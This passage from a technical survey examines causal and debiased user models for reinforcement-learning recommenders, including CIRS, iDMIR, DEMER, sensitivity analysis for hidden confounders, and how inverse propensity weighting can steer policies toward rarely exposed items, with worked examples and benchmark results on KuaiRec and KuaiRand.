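The CIRS paper justifies the separate decay by the difference in units, since the Kuaishou log measures time in seconds and a simulated session measures it in steps. But that difference requires only a conversion. If people spend ten seconds on a typical video, a τ of 50 seconds corresponds to a τ* of five steps. Searching over τ* also allows the effect to fade faster or more slowly than it did in the log.

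The scale factor γ* is not a unit conversion, because the sum in the formula has no units. The parameters α and β already determine how strongly repetition reduces satisfaction, so for the same sum, a γ* of 10 makes simulated users ten times as sensitive as the fitted model implies. In the worked example, this changed which video had the higher reward.

Gao and colleagues report that CIRS with suitable values of τ and τ* beats the version without the causal part. They judge each pair of values by total satisfaction in KuaiEnv, the same measure they use to compare the methods. If they chose the final values from those scores, the comparison favours CIRS, because the version without the causal part has no repetition settings to tune.

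A stronger control would be a plain repetition penalty with the same α and β for everyone, and with its strength and decay tuned as freely as those in CIRS. If CIRS beat that control, the advantage would come from the sensitivities learned from the log; otherwise, a tuned preference for variety would explain the results just as well, without any causal estimate. *Datasets and environments for CIRS (TOIS 23)* (2024) makes the data and environments public, so other researchers could run this comparison and also count how often each policy chooses videos with few logged responses.

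## User models that allow for hidden causes and changing popularity

CIRS accounts for repetition, which developers can compute from the log. Other causes are harder to include because they change from month to month or because the log doesn't record them.

Take a shop with 1,000 visitors a month that sells pumpkin lanterns and Christmas trees (the figures are invented):

| Item | Month | Visitors who saw it | Share who would click |
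|---|---|---|---|
| Pumpkins | October | 500 | 0.60 |
| Pumpkins | December | 20 | 0.10 |
| Trees | October | 20 | 0.10 |
| Trees | December | 500 | 0.60 |

Each holiday raises both how often its product is shown and how often users click on it. A user model that ignores the date attributes this effect to the item, and predicts a click rate of 302 / 520, or 0.58, for both products in both months. A policy trained on this model therefore gets the same predicted reward for showing trees or pumpkins in December, and the prediction for every pumpkin it shows that month has an exploitable error of 0.48.

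Weights based on average popularity don't fix this, as Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) point out with a similar example in *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation*. Both products reach an average of 260 visitors a month, so every response gets a weight of about 3.8. But only 20 visitors saw a pumpkin in December, so their responses should have a weight of 50. The average-based weight over-corrects by treating pumpkins as popular when they are rare, so those responses get about a thirteenth of the influence they should. December's tree responses should have a weight of 2, so they count almost twice as much as they should.

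As with the news clip, even correct monthly weights would only give an average over both months (0.35 for pumpkins), so the user model also needs the date or the item's current popularity as an input. The log records the date of a holiday, but if a television programme caused the rush for trees, the jump in popularity might be the only sign of it in the log.

### Removing the effect of popularity

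Popularity can itself be a common cause of what people are shown and what they choose. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Addressing Unmeasured Confounder for Recommendation with Sensitivity Analysis* that recommenders trained on past behaviour tend to show what was popular, and that people follow the crowd.

Two methods from 2021 correct for this in single predictions. *Popularity deconfounding* (PD) models clicks as the user's interest multiplied by a popularity factor, then ranks items by interest alone. If a film's click score is 0.6 and its popularity factor is 1.5, the interest is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4. A variant, PDA, also uses a forecast of popularity in the ranking, because popularity can also reflect quality.

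*DICE* learns separate representations of interest and conformity for each user and item. Luo and colleagues give the example of a woman who watches an action film because it is popular, from which a recommender wrongly infers that she likes action films. DICE uses the fact that choosing an obscure film over a popular one is better evidence of interest than the reverse choice.

PD and DICE don't model how a user's preferences change during a session, so a policy can't use them alone to plan several steps ahead.

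### The causal graph of iDMIR

Li, Cai and colleagues propose iDMIR, which combines a user model with a policy. Its causal graph corresponds to three main equations:

- popularity: zₜ = f(zₜ₋₁)
- preference: sₜ = ρ(sₜ₋₁, Gₜ)
- response: yₜ = g(sₜ, aₜ, zₜ, c)

Here aₜ is the item shown at step t, and Gₜ describes the behaviour of the user's contacts in a social network. The preference sₜ and the fixed context c are *latent*, meaning the log doesn't contain them and the model has to infer them.

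The user model estimates the response under the intervention do(aₜ), in which the recommender shows item aₜ regardless of who would normally see it. Suppose half of December's visitors are hosts expecting guests and would click on a tree with probability 0.9, while the others would click with probability 0.3. If the old recommender showed trees to nine hosts for every non-host, the average click rate in the log is 0.84. Under the intervention, the average is 0.60, because half of all visitors are hosts.

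iDMIR doesn't know who the hosts are, so it averages over the possible values of the latent variables:

P(yₜ | do(aₜ), past) = ∫ P(yₜ | sₜ, c, aₜ, zₜ) × P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, Gₜ, aₜ, zₜ) × P(c | previous step) dsₜ dc

The first factor is the probability of a click given a particular preference and context, and the other two are the probabilities of that preference and context.

The middle factor is questionable because it depends on aₜ, even though the item shown doesn't affect the current preference in the equations above. If the model learns this factor from the log, the old recommender's choice of a tree becomes evidence that the visitor is a host. The estimate then moves back toward 0.84, which is the distortion that the intervention should remove.

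Training uses *variational inference*. One set of networks guesses the latent variables from recorded data, another predicts the responses from those guesses, and training adjusts both to maximise

average log-probability of the responses − mismatch penalties

Up to a constant, this quantity, the *evidence lower bound*, can't exceed the log-probability of the data. The penalties measure how much the guesses about preference and context differ from the model's prior distributions for them. Li, Cai and colleagues treat the preference as a single value with no uncertainty, which makes its penalty zero, and use a normal distribution as the prior for the context.

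### When the latent variables can be recovered

Many sets of latent variables can explain the same clicks, so accurate predictions don't show that a model has found the real ones. Li, Cai and colleagues therefore prove that the preference variables are *identifiable*: with enough data, each learned variable corresponds to one true variable, perhaps on a different scale. The theorem takes the causal graph as correct and makes three further assumptions:

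- Every value of the latent variables is possible, and their probabilities vary smoothly.
- Given the previous state, the social network, the item and its popularity, the latent variables are independent of each other.
- The social network varies enough. For n preference variables, the proof needs 2n + 1 sufficiently different states of the network.

The third assumption matters most because changes in contacts' behaviour shift the user's preference without changing how preference produces a response. Enough such shifts give a system of equations that rules out false mixtures of the variables. A preference made up of 64 numbers, the size used in iDMIR's networks, would need 129 different states of contacts' behaviour. A fourth, similar condition lets the model recover the context as a whole, though not each of its parts.

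The implementation breaks the first assumption, because a preference with a single possible value doesn't have a smooth distribution. The proof also relies on recovering the latent variables from the response, which is impossible when the response is a yes or no and the preference has dozens of components. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained user model is unbiased, even if the causal graph is right.

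### Separating the user model's gain from the policy's

iDMIR's *contrastive policy* avoids treating unseen items as dislikes. It splits the user's history into liked and disliked items, passes both lists through the same recurrent network, and subtracts the second result from the first. Items that match this difference get higher scores. The recorded dislikes still come only from items that the old recommender chose to show.

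The tests used data from three review sites. Simulated users accepted items with probabilities from matrix factorisation, and lost interest when the recommender repeated an item. The table gives the hit ratio, roughly the share of the first 20 recommendations that users accepted, for iDMIR and two earlier methods:

| Method | Ciao | Epinions | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA | 0.334 | 0.295 | 0.407 |
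| Pseudo Dyna-Q | 0.409 | 0.529 | 0.632 |
| iDMIR | 0.500 | 0.572 | 0.641 |

PDA scored 0.266, 0.205 and 0.284. It beat LightGCN, an ordinary static recommender, on Ciao and Yelp but not on Epinions, where LightGCN scored 0.220.

These results provide little evidence about holidays or hidden causes, because the simulated users have fixed tastes apart from tiring of repeats. Their responses don't depend on changing popularity or on friends, the two influences that iDMIR's user model adds. Their "true" preferences also come from matrix factorisation of the logged ratings, so they may contain the same exposure bias.

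Li, Cai and colleagues ran two ablations, tests that remove or swap one part of a method. Without its user model, iDMIR still beat other methods that train without one, so the contrastive policy accounts for part of the gain. Adding the user model improved results for both the contrastive policy and conventional ones such as DQN.

But both ablations compare a corrected user model with no user model. Even a plain user model can help a great deal by generating practice sessions, as the KuaiRec results showed. Measuring the gain from correction would require training the same contrastive policy on an uncorrected user model. The published algorithm also refits the user model on simulated sessions, so the model can be trained on its own errors, as in FeedRec.

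### Treating a hidden cause as another participant

DEMER, an earlier method, comes from the ride-hailing company Didi Chuxing, which recommends daily programmes to help drivers complete more orders. Drivers' responses also depend on special events that the log doesn't record. DEMER represents these influences as a third participant alongside the platform and the driver (Shang, Qin and colleagues, 2019, *Environment Reconstruction with Hidden Confounders for Reinforcement Learning based Recommendation*).

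The platform recommends a programme. A hidden policy then produces an extra influence in the same format as a programme, and the driver responds to both. Since nobody can observe that influence, DEMER trains the hidden policy and the driver as one network. The network receives a reward when a discriminator classifies its simulated sessions as real.

This design is seriously limited because the hidden policy's only inputs are the driver's recorded situation and the recommended programme. If two drivers have the same records but only one is near a concert, DEMER cannot distinguish them. In the published equations, the hidden influence also comes after the platform's choice and affects only the driver's response, so within a step it isn't a common cause of the choice and the response.

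An artificial test of DEMER has the same limitation. The platform raised a driver's activity when it was below 10, and the hidden factor lowered it when it was above 8. DEMER recovered these rules more accurately than MAIL, a similar method without a hidden policy. But the hidden factor was a fixed function of recorded quantities, so a flexible enough model could have learned its effect without representing it separately. The test suggests that including a hidden policy makes learning easier, but it doesn't show that DEMER can recover a cause missing from the log.

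On real data, DEMER assigned a higher average log-likelihood to drivers' later responses than MAIL did (21.2 against 14.5). Its simulated trend in driver income also correlated more closely with the real one (0.86 against 0.79), but MAIL's correlation was slightly higher for completed orders (0.81 against 0.79). Shang and colleagues then fitted two test simulators to later data, one with each method. The policy trained on DEMER led to more completed orders in both, including the one built with MAIL.

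They also ran a live test in three cities, randomly assigning half the drivers in each to the new policy and half to the existing one. Completed orders rose by 11.74 per cent relative to the existing policy, and driver income by 8.71 per cent. This is strong evidence that the new policy worked better, but it doesn't show how much the hidden policy contributed, because no drivers received recommendations from a policy trained on MAIL.

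In the iDMIR experiments, DEMER's hit ratios on the three datasets were 0.479, 0.432 and 0.461. GAIL, a related imitation method without a hidden policy, scored 0.461, 0.423 and 0.473. DEMER was slightly better on the first two datasets and slightly worse on the third, so these results don't suggest a consistent benefit from the hidden policy.

### Hidden states in newer simulators

Newer simulators often use language models to infer what kind of user they are simulating. The user model by Li, Xu and colleagues uses each person's engagement history to infer how they behave. This can capture a lasting trait, such as an interest in chess, if the history shows signs of it.

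*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) explains that a label added after a session can introduce a new bias. Suppose developers label users "impatient" if they quit within five videos. Some of them quit because the old recommender made poor choices. A simulator that receives this label at the start of a session already has information about how the session ended under the old policy, so it will make those users quit early even if a new policy chooses well.

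The paper's remedies include using only labels that were available before the session began and having the simulator predict the user's current state at each step before it predicts the response. A third is to give the simulator information about the new policy, so that it can learn how a label's meaning changes with the policy. These remedies keep later information from leaking into earlier predictions, but they don't account for causes that were never logged.

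Generating counterfactual examples isn't enough either. *AlignUSER* (2026) trains simulated users with alternative actions that a language model generates, and reports a positive correlation with live test results. But it acknowledges that the language model's biases can distort the simulated users' motives, and that the system sometimes predicts implausible next states.

### Hidden causes that the log can't rule out

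The chess video's log could have arisen in two ways. If the old recommender chose the video's 13 viewers at random, the log's average of 0.74 is correct. If it found the chess players through searches that nobody stored, the true average is 0.27. No method of fitting the log can determine which of these happened.

More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two worlds. Luo and colleagues note that conclusions remain sensitive to causal assumptions however large the sample is. According to *Debiasing Recommendation by Learning Identifiable Latent Confounders* (2023), an unbiased estimate is generally impossible without further information about the hidden causes. Identification theorems supply that information as assumptions, such as iDMIR's assumption that the social network varies enough. The theorems exclude one of the two worlds only if their assumptions are true.

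*Sensitivity analysis* instead asks how much the answer could change if a hidden cause had a given strength. Ding and colleagues use a number Γ to limit how far the true odds of exposure can differ from the estimated odds. If the estimated propensity is p, the correct weight then lies between

1 + (1/p − 1) / Γ and 1 + (1/p − 1) × Γ

For the chess video, p is 0.013, which gives an ordinary weight of 77. The true weights are 10 for players and 300 for others, so Γ must be at least 8.4 for the range of weights to include both. With Γ at 8.4, the weights range from 10 to about 640, and the average could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.90. These bounds include the true average of 0.27, but they are too wide to determine whether the video is worth showing. We also can't tell from the log whether Γ should be 8.4 rather than 2.

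The Robust Deconfounder trains the model to minimise the weighted loss under the worst weights in the range. In the IPS version, the loss is highest when every weight is at its upper limit, because errors are never negative. All 13 chess responses then have the same weight, so the weights cancel and the prediction stays at 0.74. *Cross-Head Attention Uplift Network with Inverse Propensity Score under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) adds a penalty intended to keep the worst-case weights feasible.

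Ding and colleagues also offer a benchmarked version that subtracts an existing model's error from the new model's error on each response. The worst case gives high weights to responses where the new model is worse and low weights to those where it is better. If the loss is still negative under these weights, the new model very probably has a lower error than the existing one over all user-item pairs, provided that the true weights lie in the range and there are enough data.

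One value of Γ may not suit every user and item. Li (2026) proposes separate values in *PUID*, arguing that hidden causes matter less where recorded features predict exposure well. But the published formula makes Γ larger, and so allows for more hidden influence, when those features are more informative. Another passage assumes that hidden features are informative in proportion to recorded ones, which would justify the formula. We can't tell from the log which assumption is right.

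Developers can at least compare a hypothetical hidden cause with known ones. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) puts the critical strength of a hidden cause at explaining 1.31 per cent of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome. It suggests using the strongest recorded cause as a benchmark. For a general outcome, this was total device usage. In *Sensitivity Analysis via the Proportion of Unmeasured Confounding*, Bonvini and Kennedy (2022) vary the share of cases that hidden causes affect.

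Limits on propensities apply only if the true propensity lies within a finite distance of the estimated one, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Removing Hidden Confounding in Recommendation*. If the old recommender had shown the chess video only to chess players, everyone else's true propensity would be zero, and no finite Γ would cover it.

Random exposure could distinguish the two chess worlds, but its results apply only to the conditions under which the data was collected. A random sample collected in June won't show how many people would click on a Christmas tree in December.

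## Why weighting can raise the error on rarely exposed items

Even with correct propensities and no hidden causes, weighting can steer a policy toward poor items. The argument has four premises:

1. An item that the old recommender rarely showed has a small propensity, so each of its responses gets a large weight.
2. Large weights make the predictions for such items follow a few responses closely, including the part that is due to chance.
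3. A policy learns to choose the items with the highest predictions.
4. The highest of many noisy predictions is usually too high.

If all four hold, a policy trained on the corrected user model will favour rarely exposed items that happened to do well in the log.

### How much variance the weights add

The IPS loss equals the true loss only on average over many possible logs. If pairs enter the log independently and the propensities are correct, its variance is

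Var(L_IPS) = (1/N²) Σ d² × (1 − p) / p

For a cooking video with a propensity of 0.5, the factor (1 − p) / p is 1. For an opera video with a propensity of 0.005, it is 199, so an equally large prediction error adds 199 times as much variance. *StableDR* (Li, Zheng and Wu, 2022) gives the version for estimated propensities, which replaces the factor with p(1 − p) / p̂². If the estimate p̂ is a tenth of the true value, the pair adds 100 times as much variance as it would with the true propensity, and this variance grows without limit as p̂ approaches zero.

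For a log of a given size, uneven propensities make the weighted loss more variable. Suppose half of all pairs have a propensity of 0.5 and half have 0.005, so the log holds about a quarter of the table. If every pair had the average propensity instead, the log would be the same size, but the standard deviation of the loss would be about a sixth as large (assuming equal errors on all pairs). The bound that Schnabel and colleagues prove on the error of the IPS estimate would shrink even more, to about a thirty-sixth, because it allows for the worst case.

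Such small propensities are common. *TDR-CL* (2022) describes them as inevitable when exposures are sparse, and *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) reports that its estimator for click data can have a large variance because of them, especially when some items are rarely shown.

The formula covers only the randomness in which pairs enter the log, but people's responses vary too. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, built a toy log that illustrates this. Each of 1,000 simulated users saw five of 200 items. The most popular item appeared about 125 times on average, and the least popular less than once. Raja and Vats drew every click probability from the same distribution, with a mean of 0.29, so the items' true click rates, averaged over users, were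 nearly equal. Yet the logged click rates of the rarely shown items varied widely.

### Effective sample size

A common summary of the damage is the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) credits the formula to Kish (1965) and interprets its result as the number of cases that effectively contribute to a weighted sample. If all weights are equal, the formula gives the number of responses. If one of 100 responses has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1, it gives about 4.

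Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, point out that the noise also depends on the responses, which the formula ignores. They also found that the usual confidence intervals for weighted averages are too narrow in small samples. A developer who estimates the noise from the weighted log may therefore underestimate it, particularly when the effective sample size is low.

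### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a developer has an unbiased estimate of the value of each of several options and picks the option with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will still turn out worse than its estimate on average, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

The disappointment is larger when the options are closer in true value. According to the corrected figures in Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, it averages 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error for three equally good options, 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. It also grows with the number of options, averaging about 2.0 standard deviations for 30 equally good options with normally distributed errors and about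 3.2 for 900.

An option can be the best choice even if it turns out worse than estimated. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of value. If all the estimates are equally noisy and developers know nothing else about the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. But unequal exposure makes some estimates much noisier than others, and a poor option with a noisy estimate can then overtake a good option with a precise one.

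Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a limit on the resulting loss. In a slightly simplified form, it is

loss from the choice ≤ underestimate of the best option + largest overestimate of any option

Because of the second term, one large overestimate can do serious harm even if the other predictions are accurate. Buckman and colleagues expect this to be common, because most tasks have many bad policies, few good ones, and too little data to tell them apart.

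The curse requires a policy that picks the item with the highest prediction. Sani, Hosseini and Rabiee (2023) observe in *Epsilon non-Greedy* that recommenders with debiased models often do this.

### A catalogue of 1,000 items

As a numerical example, an invented catalogue has 100 common items, each with 10,000 exposures and a true click rate of 0.10, and 900 rare items, each with 20 exposures and a true click rate of 0.05. All users are alike, so any common item is the best choice.

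A typical rare item gets one click in 20 exposures. But among 900 rare items, the luckiest gets at least five clicks in about nine out of ten logs, and usually exactly five, which is a logged rate of 0.25. The luckiest common item gets about 1,075 clicks in 10,000 exposures, a rate of about 0.11.

The user model makes one prediction per item and shrinks it toward 0.10, which is close to the average click rate in the log, with a penalty strength λ of 1,000:

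prediction = (weighted clicks + 1,000 × 0.10) / (weighted exposures + 1,000)

Without weights, the luckiest rare item scores (5 + 100) / (20 + 1,000), or 0.103. The best common item scores (1,075 + 100) / (10,000 + 1,000), or 0.107, so the policy chooses the common item, and its exploitable error is only 0.007.

Suppose we now weight the log so that every item counts equally and the weights average 1. There are 1,018,000 exposures, so each item gets a total weight of 1,018. Each exposure of a rare item then has a weight of 50.9, and each exposure of a common item has a weight of about 0.1.

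| Item | True rate | Prediction without weights | Prediction with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiest rare item | 0.05 | 0.103 | 0.176 |
| Best common item | 0.10 | 0.107 | 0.104 |

The policy now chooses the rare item, which has an exploitable error of 0.126, and users click half as often as before. About 68 of the 900 rare items have at least three clicks, which is enough to outscore every common item, so a policy that shows ten different items in a session would show only these rare ones.

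The effective sample size is about 22,200, or 2 per cent of the log. Jeunen and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies each weight by the size of the response, so only clicks count in this example. That version gives an effective sample size of about 1,300.

A standard accuracy test would nevertheless favour the weighted model. The root-mean-square error on rare items falls from 0.049 to 0.035, because the unweighted model predicts nearly 0.10 for all of them. The error on common items also falls slightly. If a policy chose items at random, weighting would halve its exploitable error, from 0.044 to 0.022. But weighting raises the exploitable error of the policy that picks the highest prediction, because that error depends on the largest overestimate rather than the typical error.

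### How much depends on the penalty

The weights raise the error here by weakening the penalty. Without a penalty, the weights would cancel out, and the weighted and unweighted fits would both rank the luckiest rare item first, with an estimate of 0.25.

In the weighted fit, all items have the same total weight, so the penalty pulls every prediction toward 0.10 by the same proportion and can't change their order. For any λ, the item with the highest logged click rate has the highest prediction, whether that rate comes from 20 exposures or 10,000.

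In the unweighted fit, the penalty has the most effect on items with little data, which protects the policy. But λ has to exceed about 400 to keep the lucky item out of first place. Developers who chose λ to minimise the average error over the log would choose about 20. The lucky item would then score (5 + 2) / (20 + 20), or 0.175, and rank first even without weights. Developers who tuned the weighted fit for equal accuracy on every item would choose a λ of about 970, close to the value in the example, and the item would again score about 0.18.

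An unweighted model is protected against large errors on rarely exposed items only if its penalty is strong, and weighting removes that protection. Comparing the two models at the same penalty strength λ can therefore exaggerate the harm from weighting. Schnabel and colleagues chose λ separately for each model, which is fairer. In their MovieLens experiment, the weighted model had the lower mean squared error at every strength of selection they tested. However, that kind of measure also favours weighting in this catalogue.

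### A good item among the rare ones

Suppose the catalogue also contains a rare item with a true click rate of 0.30, by far the highest in the catalogue, and it gets the expected six clicks in 20. Without weights it scores 0.104, so the policy chooses the common item, which scores 0.107. With weights the rare item scores 0.201 and the policy chooses it, even though the user model still underestimates its click rate by about 0.10.

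Chance variation in the log matters here too. The good item often gets fewer than six clicks, and one of the 900 poor items sometimes gets six or more. If the policy breaks ties at random, the weighted model leads it to the good item in about 61 per cent of logs, and the average true click rate is about 0.20. The unweighted model leads it there only when the good item happens to get unusually many clicks, and the average rate is about 0.12.

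If the good item doesn't exist, users click at a rate of 0.05 under the weighted model instead of 0.10. Weighting therefore raises the expected click rate in this example if the chance that the catalogue contains such an item is at least a little more than one in three. Developers can't determine that chance from a log with 20 exposures per item, because an item that got five clicks by luck looks almost the same as a good item that got six.

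### More exposures for every rare item

With 2,000 exposures for each rare item, chance matters much less. The luckiest poor item now has about 133 clicks, a logged rate of 0.066.

| Item | True rate | Prediction without weights | Prediction with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luckiest poor rare item | 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.075 |
| Best common item | 0.10 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Good rare item | 0.30 | 0.233 | 0.247 |

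The false winner has disappeared, and both fits find the good item. The effective sample size is about 78 per cent of the log.

Rare items would need far fewer than 2,000 exposures to reach this point. With 300 exposures each, a poor item would outscore the best common item in only about one weighted log in 50. KuaiRand's training log has roughly 190 responses per video on average, and KuaiRec's has about 1,170, so an average video in KuaiRec would be safe by this standard. But a recommender predicts what each kind of user will like. If an item's 2,000 exposures are spread evenly over 100 groups of users with different tastes, a model that treats the groups separately has only 20 exposures for each prediction.

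### When the large weights fall on low ratings

In the catalogue, propensities depend only on the item, so all of a rare item's responses, including chance clicks, get the same large weight. Under positivity bias, by contrast, low ratings get larger weights than high ratings.

Suppose a small service has 100 listeners, of whom 20 would rate the divisive song 5 and 80 would rate it 1, so its true average is still 1.8. With the same propensities as before, the log would contain about four 5s and one 1. Those ratings average 4.2. Weighting lowers the average to 1.84, which removes nearly all of the exploitable error even with only five ratings.

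Weighting can lower a song's average rating when the log contains a low rating to weight up. But in about 38 per cent of logs, none of the 80 listeners who would rate the song 1 leaves a rating. If the song then has four 5s, its average is 5 with any weights. A policy choosing among many such songs would pick the ones with no ratings from listeners who dislike them.

A penalty reduces this error, especially when the ratings are weighted. Suppose developers pull each song's score toward the overall average with a strength of 5. Without weights, that average is 4.16 and the song with four 5s scores 4.5. With weights that average 1 over the log, each 5 has a weight of only 0.25, so the four ratings together count as about one. The overall average is now 1.8, and the song scores 2.3. That is still 0.5 stars too high, compared with 2.7 without weights.

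How weighting affects exploitable error depends on whether the largest weights fall on the responses that make an item look good. Weights based on the rating usually reduce the influence of those responses, while weights based on the item's popularity increase it whenever the item is rare. Weights based on both can either reduce or increase it.

### Items that share features

The catalogue example also assumes that the user model learns about each item separately. Real user models, such as matrix factorisation and DeepFM, share information between items.

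Suppose the 900 rare items belong to 30 categories of 30 items each, and the model makes one prediction per category. Each prediction would then use 600 exposures. The luckiest category would have a logged click rate of about 0.07, well below the rate for the common items, so the policy would choose correctly even with weights.

But sharing data across a category would also hide the good item. If it replaced one of the 30 items in a category, it would raise the category's true average only from 0.05 to 0.058. A model with both a category effect and an effect for each item could recover it, though the item effects would bring back some of the noise. Sharing can also bias the estimate for any item that differs from its neighbours. The catalogue is probably closer to a worst case than to a typical service, but the studies cited here don't measure how much of the noise on rare items shared features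 remove.

### Neural networks that hardly respond to weights

Weighting may have no lasting effect on large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, weighting either class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected the results early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, networks trained with very different weights classified about the same share of test images as dogs.

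On a typical test image, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted versions agreed on the label. Versions that differed only in their random starting values agreed 78 per cent of the time. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine runs before comparing the different weights. Still, the figures suggest the weights mattered little. Byrd and Lipton found the same fading effect in a language model that judged whether two sentences meant the same thing.

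Weights affect where a simple model makes its errors when it cannot fit every training example. A large network may be able to classify every training example correctly, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift. Earlier work on linear models found that when a straight line can separate two classes, the final boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a theoretical account of why the effect of weighting fades. According to the summary of this theory in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect how well a network predicts new cases after a limited amount of training.

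The effect of weighting also depends on training choices. Byrd and Lipton found that part of it was restored by an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, and by batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, but not by dropout, which switches off random units during training. They object that, with an L2 penalty, the strength of the weighting depends on a setting that developers chose for other reasons.

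These experiments involved images and sentences with fairly clear labels. Clicks are less predictable, since two people with the same recorded history can respond differently to the same video. If a user model can't tell the two people apart, it can't fit both responses, so the weights still affect what it learns. Many recommenders also use a penalty or stop training early. Raja and Vats used early stopping with LightGCN, a neural recommender, and the weighted versions scored consistently higher than the unweighted one. They also computed the scores with inverse propensity weights, which may favour the models trained that way, but weighting the training clearly had an effect. The inverse weights in TIPS also affected an attention-based network.

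A network is still subject to the optimizer's curse even if the weights don't affect what it learns. If it can fit every response in the log, it can also fit five lucky clicks on a poor item, and a policy can exploit the resulting overestimate with or without weighting.

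## What happened when policies were trained on corrected models

The imaginary catalogue of 1,000 items shows how weighting can backfire. In a 2023 paper, Gao and colleagues tested weighting with logs from real users. They trained one policy on a plain user model and another on a user model corrected with IPS weights, then tested both on KuaiRec and KuaiRand. The weights made little difference on KuaiRec but cut total reward on KuaiRand by two-thirds.

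### The results on KuaiRec and KuaiRand

Gao and colleagues call the plain version MBPO, short for model-based policy optimisation. Both versions use DeepFM as the user model and train the policy with an actor-critic method, in which one network picks the videos and another estimates the return. The researchers ran 100 test sessions after each of 200 epochs and report the average over all epochs. A session ended after 30 videos, or earlier if a video shared a category with any of the four before it.

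| Measure | KuaiRec, plain | KuaiRec, weighted | KuaiRand, plain | KuaiRand, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per video | 0.770 | 0.767 | 0.431 | 0.216 |
| Videos per session | 15.6 | 16.7 | 25.3 | 16.8 |
| Total reward per session | 12.0 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 3.6 |
| Share of picks from dominant categories | 0.362 | 0.215 | 0.306 | 0.201 |

On KuaiRec, the reward is viewing time divided by the length of the video. The weighted policy earned no more reward per video than the plain policy, and its total was 0.8 higher only because its sessions lasted about one video longer. That gain is also smaller than the variation of about 1.3 that Gao and colleagues report for each total.

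On KuaiRand, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Users clicked half as often under the weighted policy as under the plain policy, and their sessions were a third shorter. If the sessions had been equally long, the lower click rate alone would have reduced the total reward to about 5.5.

These figures are averages over the whole of training, so poor results early in training count against a policy as much as those at the end. They therefore can't show whether the weighted policy got worse as it trained, which we would expect if it was exploiting errors in its user model.

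The published results also include true reward but not the user model's predictions, so exploitable error can't be calculated from them. On KuaiRand, users clicked on 22 per cent of the weighted policy's picks. If the user model had predicted 60 per cent for those picks, the exploitable error would be 0.38. It would be zero if the model had predicted 22 per cent, and the policy would then have done badly because the model underrated better videos.

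The plain policy also had more room for improvement on KuaiRec than on KuaiRand. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on the true rewards, and these collected 1.56 per video on KuaiRec and 0.50 on KuaiRand. The plain policy collected about half as much on KuaiRec, and weighting recovered none of the difference. ROLeR, a method that adjusts each user's predicted rewards using those of similar users, reached 1.23, so better predictions seem possible from the same log. On KuaiRand, the plain policy already collected 86 per cent as much as the policy trained on true rewards, so a correction could add little. These comparisons are rough, like the earlier one of total rewards.

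### A shift toward uncommon categories

Gao and colleagues call a category dominant if it is among the most popular ones that together cover 80 per cent of the items in the training data. On KuaiRec, 12 of the 31 categories are dominant, and on KuaiRand, 13 of the 46 are. A policy that picked every category equally often would take about 39 per cent of its videos from dominant categories on KuaiRec and 28 per cent on KuaiRand. The plain policy was close to this, at 36 and 31 per cent. The weighted policy took only about 20 per cent on both, so it favoured uncommon categories.

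We would expect this if weighting sent the policy toward items with little data. But a category's size is a poor guide to any one video in it, since both common and uncommon categories can contain hits and obscure videos. The benchmark of equal picks is also approximate, because a video can belong to several categories.

The session lengths on KuaiRand are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the weighted policy did poorly because of "an excessive bias toward exploration". Under the quitting rule, a policy that spread its picks over many categories would keep users longer, but the weighted policy lost them sooner. A low share of dominant categories doesn't require variety, since a policy that showed only opera could have a share of zero and would lose every user at the second video. The weighted policy probably kept showing videos from a few uncommon categories.

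### Variance or wrong propensities

Gao and colleagues attribute the result on KuaiRand to the high variance of IPS. This is plausible because KuaiRand's training log has only 53 responses per user, compared with about 1,750 in KuaiRec's, so a few heavily weighted responses can have much more influence on KuaiRand.

Zhang and colleagues give results for the same two methods on Coat and Yahoo!R3, where the rewards are star ratings and every session lasts the full 30 rounds:

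| Dataset | Pairs in the training log | Responses per item | Total reward, plain | Total reward, weighted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | 16.3% | 1,170 | 12.0 | 12.8 | +7% |
| Coat | 8.0% | 23 | 71.2 | 73.9 | +4% |
| Yahoo!R3 | 2.0% | 312 | 64.6 | 57.8 | −10% |
| KuaiRand | 0.7% | 190 | 10.9 | 3.6 | −67% |

Weighting did worse on datasets where the log covered a smaller share of the pairs. This supports the variance explanation, but only weakly, because there are just four datasets and they differ in many other ways. The number of responses per item doesn't fit the pattern, since weighting helped for coats, which had only 23 responses each, and hurt for songs, which had 312. Variance could still explain this if the weights were more uneven for songs. The most-rated song on Yahoo!R3 has about 90 times as many ratings as the least-rated one, whereas Coat's workers each had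 to rate 24 coats, which probably kept the propensities closer together.

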